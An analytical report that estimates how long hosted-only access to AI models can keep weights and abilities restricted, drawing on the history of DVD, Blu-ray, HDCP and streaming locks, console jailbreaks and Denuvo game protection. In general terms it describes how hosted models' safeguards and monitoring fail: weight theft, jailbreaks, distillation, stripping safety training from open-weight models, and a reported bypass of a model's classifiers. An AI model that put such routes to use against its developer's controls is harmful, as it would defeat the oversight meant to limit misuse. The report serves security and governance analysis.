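# How long hosted-only access to AI models can last, judged by the history of software leaks and broken copy protection

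## What does hosting a model control, and how can that control end?

With hosted access, people use an AI model over the internet while it stays on servers its developer controls. They send text, images or files and get answers back, but they never receive a copy of the model. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI favour keeping their most capable models closed, while Meta and the chipmaker NVIDIA favour letting people download theirs, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Hosting lets a company charge for each use. Some developers also count on it for safety, because whoever runs the model can watch for misuse and cut off the people responsible.

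A safety plan of that kind works only while the developer keeps control, and AI companies have hosted strong models for just a few years. Older restrictions have a longer record: copy protection on films and games, locked consoles, secret source code, and hacking tools meant for a handful of users. Comparing them with hosted models first requires knowing what a host controls and how it could lose that control.

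### Weights and requests

A trained model is essentially a long calculation that uses a fixed set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer gradually adjusts the weights until the calculation turns its inputs into useful outputs. The developer stores the weights in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

Such files are large but easy to handle. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which fill 405 gigabytes at one byte each. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running it in that form takes at least eight NVIDIA H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, excluding servers. People can also rent the chips. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the value is therefore in a file that costs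 almost nothing to copy.

Users reach a hosted model through a chat application or an API, which lets other programs send requests and receive answers. When someone uses Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, their text goes to a server, where classifiers (separate AI systems that look for misuse) examine the exchange. If the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model answers instead of Fable 5, and the user is notified. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. The company keeps a record of the exchange for 30 days. The user receives only the answer, and the model's weights stay on the server.

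### What a host can do

A host can act only on misuse that it notices, so logging comes first, but customers bargain over how much the host sees. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include customers' prompts and the model's responses. Business customers with confidential material dislike this, and OpenAI exempts some of them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that this makes some serious misuse harder to detect, because it becomes visible only across several interactions and a check on each request alone will miss it. The company has been testing automated checks that look for such patterns without showing the content to its staff. Anthropic at first allowed no exemptions for Fable 5. In September 2026 it introduced safeguards for business customers that it considers equivalent to keeping no data, according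 to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

The host can also refuse a request, close an account, or set different rules for different people. For example, Anthropic offers the same underlying model as both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos, an arrangement known as restricted release.

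Finally, the host can change a model's safeguards, or withdraw the model from all its users within hours. Anthropic did both with Fable 5 in 2026. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after the model's launch, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers describing a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the recall unjustified. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that general access resumed on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests.

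A developer that publishes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, gives up all of these powers over the downloaded copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse the release. Download sites can remove the file, which can still slow its spread, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes, but removal does not affect copies already on other people's machines. The safeguards inside those copies are also fairly easy to remove. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, one of several similar results cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*.

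### The argument for structured access

When OpenAI opened its first API in June 2020, for models from its GPT-3 family, it had three reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would bring in money, and few organisations could afford to run such large models themselves. The third reason was that misuse is hard to predict, so OpenAI (2020) thought it "inherently safer" to begin with narrow access, which it could adjust, than to release a model it could not withdraw.

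Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, generalized this reasoning and named the practice structured access. Shevlane (2022) observed that the AI community had until then mostly debated which information to publish. But AI software is also a tool that people can use remotely without owning. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's shorter account of the argument, explains that the developer can therefore set rules for use, monitor whether people follow them, and cut off those who do not. Outside researchers can also study the model through the API, which they could not do if the developer kept it entirely private.

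The argument relies on the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects become apparent, it is too late to reverse them. A host can escape the dilemma, at least in part, because it can withdraw or narrow access once harm appears. Shevlane hoped that people would understand a model's risks before its spread became irreversible. On this reading, hosting delays that spread, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts. Shevlane also noted that researchers want to see more of a model than its answers reveal, but that each further view of its workings may help an attacker steal it.

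### Four ways control can end

**The weights leak.** A thief may copy them, an employee may take them, or the developer may publish them by accident. The host cannot undo this, because its logs, classifiers and account closures work only on its own servers, which the new holder does not need. Bengio and colleagues expect stolen weights to bring risks similar to those of an open-weight release, possibly with none of the mitigations, since thieves do not face the legal and commercial pressures that make developers careful. The cost of hardware still prevents some people from running a large model, but it would do little to stop a state or a well-funded criminal group.

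**Someone uses the hosted model without permission.** An outsider may get an approved user's login, or an ordinary customer may find a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The weights stay on the server in both cases, so the host can regain much of its control if it notices the misuse. It can close the account or retrain the classifier, as Anthropic did in June, but it cannot take back answers the user has already received, and a single answer may be all an attacker wanted. Anthropic suspects that no provider can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Its stated aim is to make the broadest ones hard to find and to shut down successful attacks quickly, which relies more on the host's speed than on the strength of its safeguards.

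**Outsiders copy the model's abilities through its answers.** They ask the hosted model many questions and train their own model on the replies, a method called distillation. The resulting model has different weights but some of the same abilities. The host can interrupt the copying, and Fable 5 has classifiers to detect it, but the host cannot take back the answers already collected or any model trained on them.

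**An equivalent open-weight model appears.** Another developer can train a model of similar ability and publish its weights without any contact with the host. The host then still controls its own model, but it no longer keeps the ability from anyone and cannot reverse this. The June recall of Fable 5 is a small example. When Anthropic tried the tasks from the Amazon report on less capable models, many of them found the same software flaws as Fable 5, and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. For those tasks, withdrawing Fable 5 kept nothing from an attacker with access to the other models. Even perfect security can keep an ability hosted-only for no longer than the open-weight lag, which is the time between a hosted model's release and the release of an open-weight model of similar ability.

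### A locked copy and a withheld one

Much of the historical evidence concerns digital rights management (DRM), which means technical locks on media or software that the customer already holds. A film disc contains the whole film, and the lock only restricts which machines can play it. The player has to unlock the film to show it, so the customer also has the means of unlocking it, hidden as well as the engineers could manage. An attacker can work on the lock in private for months and make as many attempts as they like. One success may be enough to defeat the lock for everybody, because the method or the unlocked film then spreads and the studio cannot alter the discs it has sold.

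Hosting a model leaves attackers without a local copy to work on. Shevlane contrasts this with AI software that people run on their own computers. The developer of such software has to rely on licence keys and obfuscation (making code deliberately hard to read), and the user has the advantage because they hold the whole program. To attack a cloud service, someone must either break into the host's systems or go through an interface that the host can monitor.

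The time hackers needed to defeat a games console therefore shouldn't be applied directly to hosted AI, because it measures how long protection lasts on a device the attacker holds. The nearest counterpart in AI is the safety training inside an open-weight model, which Lermen and colleagues removed for under $200. Leaks of secret source code resemble the escape of weights more closely, because in both cases an organisation holds back a valuable file and a single outside copy is enough to end the secrecy. Jailbreaks share features with both kinds of case. The attacker tries repeatedly to get past the protection, as with DRM, but the protection runs on the host's systems and the host can replace it.

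A hosted model's weights are harder to isolate than a secret kept in a vault, because they have to be loaded on machines that answer requests from the public all day. Some of those machines may belong to other firms. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5 as available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where the same data retention rules apply. The weights are presumably on those companies' machines too, so there are more sites to defend.

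### Measuring how long a restriction lasts

This report compares cases as different as film discs and language models by their time to failure, which is the time from the start of a restriction to its first known break, leak or bypass. A break is a method that defeats a lock on something the attacker already has. Statisticians call a case censored if the restriction has not failed by the time observation ends. For these cases, only a minimum time to failure is known.

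Suppose three companies each keep a file secret. One file leaks after one year, another leaks after three, and the last is still secret after eight. Averaging the two leaks gives two years, which understates how long secrecy lasts because it leaves out the file that lasted longest. Counting the last file as if it had leaked at eight years raises the average to four, which is still too low because that file remains secret. A good estimate has to treat the last file as lasting at least eight years, without assuming that it has leaked or that it never will.

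GPT-3 is a real censored case, meaning one in which no failure has yet been observed. OpenAI began hosting it for outside users on 11 June 2020, and Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of any model's weights as of December 2025. As far as the public knows, GPT-3 had therefore gone about five and a half years without its weights being stolen. But if a foreign intelligence service had secretly copied them, the public record would look the same, so the first known theft may come long after the first actual one.

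How long control lasts also depends on whether one is timing the first bypass of a model's safeguards or the loss of its weights. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026, and by 12 June the US government knew of a way around its safeguards. The first known bypass therefore came within three days, even if Anthropic judged it to be minor. That doesn't show how long the company can keep the weights private.

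## How long have locks on discs, films and streams held?

Film studios have sold locked discs since about 1996, and the dates when the locks were broken are well documented because the people who broke them usually announced it. CSS, the first DVD lock, held for about three years. AACS, its successor on high-definition discs, held for eight months. HDCP, which protects the cable to the television, held for more than ten years, though it was not the strongest lock, because hackers leave a lock alone while they have an easier way to get the film.

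### The key inside the player

Encryption usually protects a message from outsiders, who don't have the key. A film studio encrypts a disc to stop its own customers from copying it, but their players have to contain a hidden key to play the film. However long that key is, the player has to use it during playback, and the customer can take the player apart.

For this reason Biddle, England and colleagues (2002), in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, considered a program easier to protect than a film. A locked program only has to resist tampering, while a film lock also has to keep a secret. Even perfect secrecy would leave a gap at the other end, since the film must leave the player as picture and sound, which the customer can record. (Distillation exploits a similar gap in hosted models.)

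### CSS: a lock nobody could repair

DVDs began using the Content Scramble System (CSS) around 1996. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, wrote in the center's *Next-Gen DVD Encryption* that he used CSS in teaching as an example of how not to do encryption. In October 1999 three programmers released DeCSS, a free program that unlocked DVDs. Only one of them, the Norwegian Jon Lech Johansen, became publicly known.

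The industry had no practical way to recover. CSS had only a few distinct player identities, each shared by many machines. Making new discs that shut out a compromised identity would have disabled the players of many innocent customers, and the studios could not change discs already sold. Volunteers still maintain a free software library for reading CSS discs and released a new version in July 2026.

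The three years that CSS lasted probably overstate its strength. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that it was broken very soon after better compression, larger disks and faster connections had made it practical to share films. Before then, few people had much reason to attack it. Any restriction's time to failure can include a period like this, when it survives because hardly anyone is trying to defeat it.

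The studios sued to stop the spread of DeCSS under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998 that prohibits trafficking in tools that defeat such locks. The appeals court in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) described the studios' fear that someone could make a virtually perfect copy of a film, which could then be "instantly distributed to countless recipients". A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen. Biddle and colleagues reported that the code meanwhile spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, and that DVDs had succeeded far beyond the industry's expectations.

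### AACS: changing the keys

The designers of the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), the lock on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, assumed that hackers would extract keys from some players. In *More AACS Cracking*, Schneier (2007) noted that both formats had ways to restore security for future films, but that nobody yet knew how well these would work.

The main one was key revocation. Each player has an identity and its own secret keys, and AACS allows about two billion identities, enough for each to belong to a single machine or at most a few. The studio scrambles each film with a random disc key, which the disc carries in a locked form that any approved player can open with its own keys. Once the AACS licensing authority learns that hackers have a player's keys, it can have new discs made on which those keys no longer open the disc key, while all other players continue to work.

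Revocation cannot protect a disc that already exists. The encrypted disc key is pressed into the plastic, so the stolen keys will open it for as long as the disc lasts. The authority also has to know which keys were stolen before it can revoke them. A hacker who builds a private player and never shares it could use the same keys for years.

The first AACS discs went on sale on 18 April 2006. By late December, hackers were unlocking individual films. On 13 February 2007, a hacker using the pseudonym Arnezami published a key that unlocked every AACS disc then on the market. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007), a series of blog posts, explained that one key was enough because all the discs used the same set of keys. The AACS licensing authority could have varied the keys from disc to disc, which would have forced Arnezami to publish many keys and reveal more about which player they came from.

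In April the authority announced updated versions of the affected software players. Without the updates, revoking the old keys would have stopped law-abiding customers from playing new discs, as Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) pointed out. The authority's contracts also entitled manufacturers to 90 days' notice. The first discs that rejected the leaked keys were therefore not due until 22 May, more than three months after Arnezami's post.

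The new discs could be copied before they went on sale. On 17 May, Engadget's *Newest AACS circumvented* (2007) reported that SlySoft, which sold copying software, could already copy a set of the *Matrix* films that had shipped early. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft had apparently taken a key from a different player and kept it secret until the AACS licensing authority had revoked all the other compromised keys. The authority could identify and revoke that key too, but only after another 90 days, giving attackers time to find more.

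The authority has continued to issue new key versions. For six of the early ones, both dates are known:

| AACS key version | First discs | First public break | Time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | 10 months |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | none (broken 5 days early) |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | less than a day |
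| 9 | about 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | 6½ months |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 6 months |

For version 1, the table measures the time until someone found the key that opened all discs; measuring until the first individual films were unlocked gives eight months. Three of the six versions lasted less than a week. The longer times for versions 9 and 12 may be overestimates, because they run until a break became public, and a company like SlySoft could have had a working key earlier. Version numbers have since passed 80, but comparable dates are missing for most of the later versions.

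Sometimes the authority was better off not revoking a key. Suppose an attacker has one player's keys, keeps them secret, and publishes only what is needed to open a few films each week. If the authority revokes the keys, the attacker no longer has a reason to hide them and can publish them, which opens every older disc. If it does nothing, most of those discs stay locked. Another post in Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) series concluded that clever attackers would release films just slowly enough to avoid revocation.

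Felten put the wider contest into a mathematical model, also part of Princeton CITP's *AACS* series. Let C be the average time that attackers need to compromise a new player. Let L be the commercial life of a disc: the extra revenue that the lock brings in is highest on release and then declines exponentially, with time constant L. If both sides play as well as they can, the studios keep a share of about

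C / (C + L)

of the extra revenue that an unbreakable lock would have earned.

A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose attackers use every key as soon as they find it, and the authority revokes it immediately. A disc released today then earns its extra revenue until the next compromise, which comes after a random time T. By then it has earned a share 1 − e^(−T/L) of that revenue. If a compromise is equally likely on every day, this share averages C/(C + L).

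Felten had no good data, but guessed that C would be measured in weeks and L in months. If C is three weeks and L is thirteen, the studios keep 3/16 of the extra revenue, or about 19%. One reader replied that no title on a current DVD sales chart had been there for more than five weeks, and suggested an L of two or three weeks. If C and L are both three weeks, the share rises to half. The model leaves out the delay in revocation. Every disc released during the three-month wait in 2007 was unprotected from its first day, so the studios did worse than the formula implies.

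### HDCP: one master key

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), developed by Intel, scrambles video on its way from a player to a screen and lets each device check that the other has a licence. The first version appeared in February 2000. A central authority uses a single master key to generate the private keys of all licensed devices. Felten warned in Princeton CITP's *HDCP* that the system would fail catastrophically once somebody recovered and published the master key. He thought its designers had probably known this and deliberately chosen a weaker scheme.

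Scott Crosby and colleagues showed in 2001 that an attacker could work out HDCP's master key from the keys of a modest number of devices. Nobody is known to have done so before the master key appeared online in September 2010. Intel confirmed on 16 September that it was genuine, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. HDCP therefore lasted under two years if the published theory counts as a break, and about ten and a half years if only the working key counts.

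The leak made revocation pointless, because anyone with the master key can generate new valid identities faster than the authority can revoke them. Yet Felten expected consumers to notice little. In Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, he wrote that mainstream manufacturers would keep buying licences and that HDCP had always been "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market". People who wanted to copy films had little use for the key, since they could already copy them from the disc. That may be why the master key stayed out of public view for nine years after Crosby's paper.

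Intel's redesigned version 2 did not last as long. Version 2.1 came out in July 2011 and was broken in August 2012. Version 2.2 followed that October, and in November 2015 a Chinese company began selling a device that got around it. Warner Bros. sued the company, and they settled in May 2016.

### Streaming: a key for each viewing

Streaming services encrypt the film, and a separate licence server supplies the key when the customer presses play. The best-known systems are Google's Widevine, Microsoft's PlayReady and Apple's FairPlay. Widevine's lowest security level, L3, relies on software alone, while at its highest, L1, a protected part of the device's processor decrypts the video.

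Google bought Widevine in December 2010. In June 2016, researchers at Ben-Gurion University found a flaw that let users save unlocked video. The security researcher David Buchanan announced in January 2019 that he had broken L3, and in 2021 researchers extracted the secret device keys behind L1 on an Android device. These breaks came roughly five and a half, eight, and more than ten years after Google's purchase. The figures are loose because Widevine is older than the purchase and Google has changed it since.

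They also don't show when copies of films first leaked. In August 2015 an episode of *Breaking Bad* circulated in ultra-high definition. Data in the file indicated that someone had recorded it from the cable to the screen, which did not require breaking Widevine.

A streaming service can use its licence server to block a browser or device it no longer trusts from playing old films as well as new ones. Disc makers never had this power. In this respect, a stream lies between a disc and a hosted model. But the film still reaches the customer's device, and the service cannot recall a copy that somebody has already made.

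### The darknet argument

Biddle and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, argued in 2002 that improving such locks would achieve little. By "darknet" they meant all the ways in which people share digital files, from swapping discs to file-sharing networks. Their argument starts from three assumptions:

- some users will be able to copy anything that is widely distributed;
- people will copy things if it is possible and they are interested;
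- fast connections link people to one another.

So only one expert has to break the lock on a film. A few people copy the unlocked film, and everyone else copies from them. A lock that defeats 99.99% of customers then protects the film no better than one that defeats half of them. Designers can try to ensure that a method for breaking one player fails on all others, but this doesn't help once an unlocked film is in circulation, because its copies have no lock.

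**Some users will be able to copy it.** Every major system described above supports this assumption, and arithmetic suggests why. Suppose only one customer in 100,000 has the skill and desire to break a lock. Among a million independent customers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or more than 99.99%. Among 100 customers, it is only 0.1%. The assumption therefore depends heavily on mass distribution, and Biddle and colleagues explicitly set aside military and industrial secrets for that reason. They also conceded that existing locks typically held for months to years, which can be long enough to protect a film while it is selling best.

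**People will copy it if they are interested.** Their interest depends on the alternatives. In 2002, Biddle and colleagues thought that only very determined or price-sensitive people would download a film when they could rent it for a few dollars. They advised sellers to compete with the darknet on convenience and price, because a stronger lock makes the legal product worse than the free one. In a discussion below his 2005 post on AACS, Felten similarly said he believed DVDs had succeeded because they were attractive and reasonably priced, and would have done as well without CSS.

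**Fast connections link them.** This was only partly true when Biddle and colleagues wrote. At the 56 kilobits per second of a typical modem, a 4.7-gigabyte DVD would have taken nearly eight days to download. Faster connections have since removed that obstacle, but lawsuits created another. Courts ordered Napster, the first popular file-sharing service, to block copyrighted songs, and its users left as the selection shrank. Its successor Gnutella had no central index to target, but most of its files came from a tiny fraction of users, whom copyright holders could identify and threaten.

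Cheap, lawful alternatives to copying, along with lawsuits, can therefore reduce copying even after a lock has failed. In the discussion with Felten, a reader named Steve Purpura said the industry had used the law to keep DVD copying products from going on general sale in the United States. Another reader thought Felten's model undervalued broken locks because it left out the hassle of getting around them. Most people, this reader argued, will not assemble a home-made solution, even if the parts are online.

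This reply weakens the argument's commercial conclusion more than its technical one. Biddle and colleagues expected a weak lock to be highly effective if people could share only within small, isolated groups, and lawsuits push people toward sharing that way. This lowered the number of people who bothered to get a copy, though it did not make an opened film secret again. That number is what matters to a studio, because its losses grow with it.

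### A model file that has escaped

The darknet argument assumes wide distribution, which does not apply to a hosted model while its weights stay on the server. Once the weights leave the server, much of the argument applies. One copy can supply everyone who wants it, and the developer, like the AACS authority in 2007, can protect its next release but not the one that other people already have.

A model's size would slow its spread only slightly. At 100 megabits per second, the 405-gigabyte file of Llama 3.1 405B would take about nine hours to download. But it would be harder to post in many places than a 16-byte AACS key. When the AACS authority demanded in 2007 that websites remove the published key, users of the news site Digg reposted it until the site gave in. Few sites can store hundreds of gigabytes for strangers, so legal threats against them might work better.

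Hardware is a bigger difference. According to Biddle and colleagues, a darknet needs almost every home to have a device that can play its files. A film plays on any cheap computer, but most people who downloaded a model like Llama 3.1 405B could not run it at home. Even so, one person who bought or rented enough hardware could run the model for many others, who would need only an internet connection.

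Cheap legal alternatives also do less for safety than they did for film revenue. If a model leaked, most companies would probably keep paying for the official version, which would protect much of the developer's income. But a developer that keeps its weights private to prevent cyberattacks, for example, is worried about a small number of people, who are the least likely to be satisfied with a monitored service or deterred by a copyright claim.

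Felten's formula may be more useful here than the date of any particular break. A leaked film stays watchable, but a leaked model matters less once open-weight models have caught up with it. If this open-weight lag is L years and a developer's weights leak every C years on average, the developer keeps roughly C/(C + L) of the benefit of secrecy. Estimates of C have to come from cases in which an organisation kept the file to itself, because the people who broke CSS and AACS could buy the discs in a shop.

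## How long have locks on game consoles and PC games held?

A games console is a computer that runs only programs its maker has approved. The maker signs each approved program with a secret key, and the console checks the signature before running it. The console doesn't need the secret key to check a signature, so the maker can keep it private, whereas every DVD player had to contain a key to the film. Attackers usually have to find a mistake in how the console checks programs. They found one within days on some devices, but the lock on one console lasted more than twelve years.

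### Twelve devices and their times

In 2007 Michael Steil took part in a talk on console security at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference, and showed a list of locked devices with the time hackers had needed to defeat each one. *Playstation 3 Hacking* (Steil, 2010) updated the list. The table below shows the twelve devices for which Steil gave a time, shortest first. His list also included the PlayStation 2, but gave no time for it.

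| Device | Year | Protection | Time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPad | 2010 | signed and encrypted start-up and programs | 1 day |
| iPhone | 2007 | signed and encrypted start-up and programs | 11 days |
| Apple TV | 2007 | signed start-up | 2 weeks |
| Wii | 2006 | encrypted start-up | 1 month |
| PlayStation Portable | 2004 | signed start-up and programs | 2 months |
| dbox2 (pay-TV receiver) | 2000 | signed operating system kernel | 3 months |
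| Xbox | 2001 | encrypted and signed start-up, signed programs | 4 months |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | signed and encrypted programs | 6 months |
| iPod | 2001 | checksum | under 12 months |
| GameCube | 2001 | encrypted start-up | 12 months |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | encrypted and signed start-up and programs, encrypted memory, hypervisor, eFuses | 12 months |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | encrypted and signed start-up and programs, hypervisor, eFuses, isolated processor core | 4 years |

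A hypervisor is a program that runs beneath the operating system and limits what it can do. eFuses are fuses in a chip that the maker can blow during an update so that the owner cannot go back to an older version with a known flaw.

Half of these devices held for three months or less, but the PlayStation 3 lasted well over a thousand times as long as the iPad. Steil thought that better-protected devices generally lasted longer. The GameCube lasted longer than its weak security would suggest, because it came out alongside the more powerful Xbox and many hackers ignored it until they had finished with the Xbox. Apple's devices also fit the pattern poorly. On paper, the iPad was at least as well protected as the first Xbox, but it lasted a day. Steil attributed the quicker failures of recent years to more people taking up hacking. The iPad also ran much the same software as the iPhone, which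 hackers had already been practising on for three years.

The times to failure are rough. Steil's 2007 list gave one month for the iPhone, and the 2010 version gave eleven days. One reader also complained that the table compared very different kinds of failure. Hackers broke the first Xbox through its start-up code, which Microsoft could not update because it was on a read-only chip. On the Xbox 360 and the PlayStation 3, they found software flaws, which the makers could fix for anyone who installed the next update. The times show when attackers first got in, but not how much access they gained or how long they kept it.

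### Why the PlayStation 3 lasted

As far as Steil knew, hackers had eventually opened every popular device that restricted its owners to approved software. Steil summed up this record in the phrase "Linux is inevitable". Linux is a free operating system that hackers like to put on locked devices because it comes with a large library of existing programs.

Hackers had taken unusually long to break the PlayStation 3's lock, and Steil thought this was because Sony had given them little reason to try. Sony sold the console with an option called Other OS, which let any owner install Linux, and sponsored a version of Linux for it. That version ran on top of the hypervisor and could not use all of the console's hardware, but Steil thought it satisfied most of the people who would otherwise have attacked the lock.

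In September 2009 Sony released a slimmer model without Other OS. George Hotz, a hacker known for his work on the iPhone, broke into the hypervisor in January 2010, but this did not lead to a working way to run unapproved software. In April an update removed Other OS from older consoles too, and owners who refused the update lost access to online features. In August an Australian company, OzMods, announced PSJailbreak, a USB device that let the console run copied games and homebrew (home-made programs that the console's maker has not approved). Hackers soon worked out how the device did this and got the method working on several other devices, so nobody had to buy the original.

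Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in November 2006. Hotz's attack came a little over three years later, and PSJailbreak came after about three years and nine months. But only eleven months passed between the first model without Other OS and PSJailbreak, which is close to the twelve months that the Xbox 360 lasted. If Steil is right about motive, those eleven months are a better measure of the lock's strength than the four years in the table. Steil even suggested that the PlayStation 3 would never have been hacked if Sony had left Other OS alone. The claim that popular locks inevitably fall would then hold only when enough skilled people have a reason to attack them.

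### Hobbyists or pirates?

Steil argued that, until PSJailbreak, hackers had attacked game consoles to run Linux or homebrew. Piracy followed as a side effect, because a console that runs any program will also run a copied game.

Many of the article's readers did not believe this. A reader called John asked why anyone would spend thousands of dollars developing a $150 add-on chip for people who write their own programs, when the buyers were obviously pirates. John said that one of the early Xbox hacks had circulated privately for loading copied games before it was released for loading Linux. John also admitted writing such a hack for piracy and adding anti-piracy features only as legal cover. A reader whom others addressed as Felix, apparently the console hacker Felix Domke who gave the 2007 talk, replied that commercial chips nearly always came after somebody else had done the original work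 for free. Felix wrote that nobody can tell in advance whether an attack will succeed, so people with money prefer to wait until a hobbyist has shown that it can be done.

Both sides could point to real cases. In 2006 hackers altered the software of the Xbox 360's disc drive so that it accepted copied games. Felix agreed that this attack was about piracy, and Steil's table leaves it out. Other OS was no use to pirates, yet they needed almost four years to get into the PlayStation 3. Either they depended on the hobbyists to go first, or the protection was good enough to stop them. Other readers doubted that the removal of Other OS had much to do with PSJailbreak, since a company could hardly have developed and manufactured such a product in the four months after Sony's April update. This objection is weaker if the removal is dated to September 2009, when Sony released the slim model without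 Other OS.

A console maker can protect its games by letting people run Linux if hobbyists supply most of the skill needed to break the console's locks, but this achieves little if pirates supply it. AI developers can use the same tactic by giving security researchers approved access to a hosted model, so that they have less reason to look for another way in. Such access would not discourage a government that wants the model's weights.

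### The Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One went on sale in November 2013, and hackers made almost no progress against its protection for more than a decade, although they eventually broke the protection on other consoles of the same generation. In March 2026, about twelve years and four months after its release, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss at the RE//verse conference. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) describes it as a complete compromise that lets the attacker run unsigned code at every level and decrypt the console's games and system software.

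All of the Xbox One's security depends on a small processor that starts first and checks the rest of the system. Its first instructions are built permanently into the chip and take up only about 19 kilobytes, so Microsoft could review them very thoroughly. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, Microsoft also disabled the connections engineers normally use to watch a chip at work, and added random delays so that an attacker could not easily tell when a given instruction would run.

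Gaasedelen attacked the hardware with voltage glitching. If the voltage supplied to a processor drops for a tiny fraction of a second, the processor may skip an instruction or carry it out wrongly. Bliss needs two glitches during one start-up. The first makes the processor skip the step that switches on memory protection. The second disrupts the processor while it copies data the attacker has prepared, so that it jumps to the attacker's code before checking any signature.

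Each glitch works about once in a hundred attempts. Both have to work in the same start-up, so even with the right timing, the attack succeeds only about once in 10,000 tries (100 × 100). Finding that timing took millions of trial runs on custom equipment that tracked the processor's activity through its power use and other electrical signals.

Microsoft cannot repair the flaw because it is in the chip itself, but Bliss works only on the original Xbox One hardware. No one is known to have broken this part of the lock on later versions, so it is still a censored case there, as it was on the original until March.

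It is hard to say how much of the twelve years is due to Microsoft's engineers. Since 2016 Microsoft has let owners switch an ordinary Xbox One into a developer mode and run their own programs, which gave hobbyists much of what Other OS had once given them. But by then the console had been on sale for more than two years, and its lock had held longer than that of any device in Steil's table except the PlayStation 3. Many of its games also came out for the PC, which would have reduced pirates' interest in the console for most of its life, and nobody has counted how many people seriously tried to break it.

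The Xbox One's security design was evidently very good, and lack of interest can't fully explain how long it held. The attack that finally opened it required specially built tools and an enormous number of restarts. Hackers also neglected the GameCube at first, but they broke it within a year of turning to it. The Xbox One's developer mode and the PC versions of its games probably did reduce the number of people testing its security.

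The Xbox One is also a reason for caution about Steil's claim that hackers had opened every popular locked device. It looked like a counterexample until March 2026, and a 2025 version of the table would have listed it as "at least eleven years". Hackers did eventually open it, but long after that had stopped mattering much to Microsoft, which had been selling the console's successor since 2020.

### What a few weeks are worth to a games publisher

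A publisher of PC games can't lock the hardware, because customers own ordinary computers and can install whatever they like, so it has to put the protection inside the game. The best-known product for this is Denuvo, owned by the security company Irdeto. Its customers have included Electronic Arts, Ubisoft, Capcom and Sony. Denuvo adds checks to a game's code to confirm that the copy has a valid licence and hasn't been altered. A conventional crack is a patch that defeats the protection on one game. To make one, a hacker has to find and disable these checks, and then start again on the next game.

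Denuvo's protection lasted much longer in some games than in others. It could fail almost at once, as Schneier on Security's *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* (2017) shows. Yet before 2026, people considered it difficult or nearly impossible to crack, according to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*.

William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, used this unevenness to measure how much revenue games keep when cracks are delayed. Volckmann's *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games* covers 86 games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers rarely disclose weekly sales, so Volckmann estimated them from the number of user reviews and players, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. Games cracked in the first week after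 release lost about 20% of their revenue, those cracked after six weeks lost about 5%, and those cracked after twelve weeks lost almost nothing.

The comparison works only if it is a matter of chance which games hackers crack early. If they started with the most popular games, for instance, the early and late groups would differ in more than the date of the crack. Volckmann looked for such patterns and found none. TechSpot reported that popularity, price and genre did not predict how quickly a game would be cracked once hackers had taken an interest in it. The study's proxies for sales are a weaker point, because people who buy a game in its first week may be more likely to review it than later customers. Summaries of the study also disagree about the average loss. Slashdot gives 19%, while heise online's *Games* gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% for the first twelve weeks.

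These figures allow an estimate of L, the time constant in Felten's model of film discs. If the revenue at stake in a PC game declines along the same kind of curve, a fall from 20% to 5% over five weeks gives

L = 5 / ln 4 ≈ 3.6 weeks.

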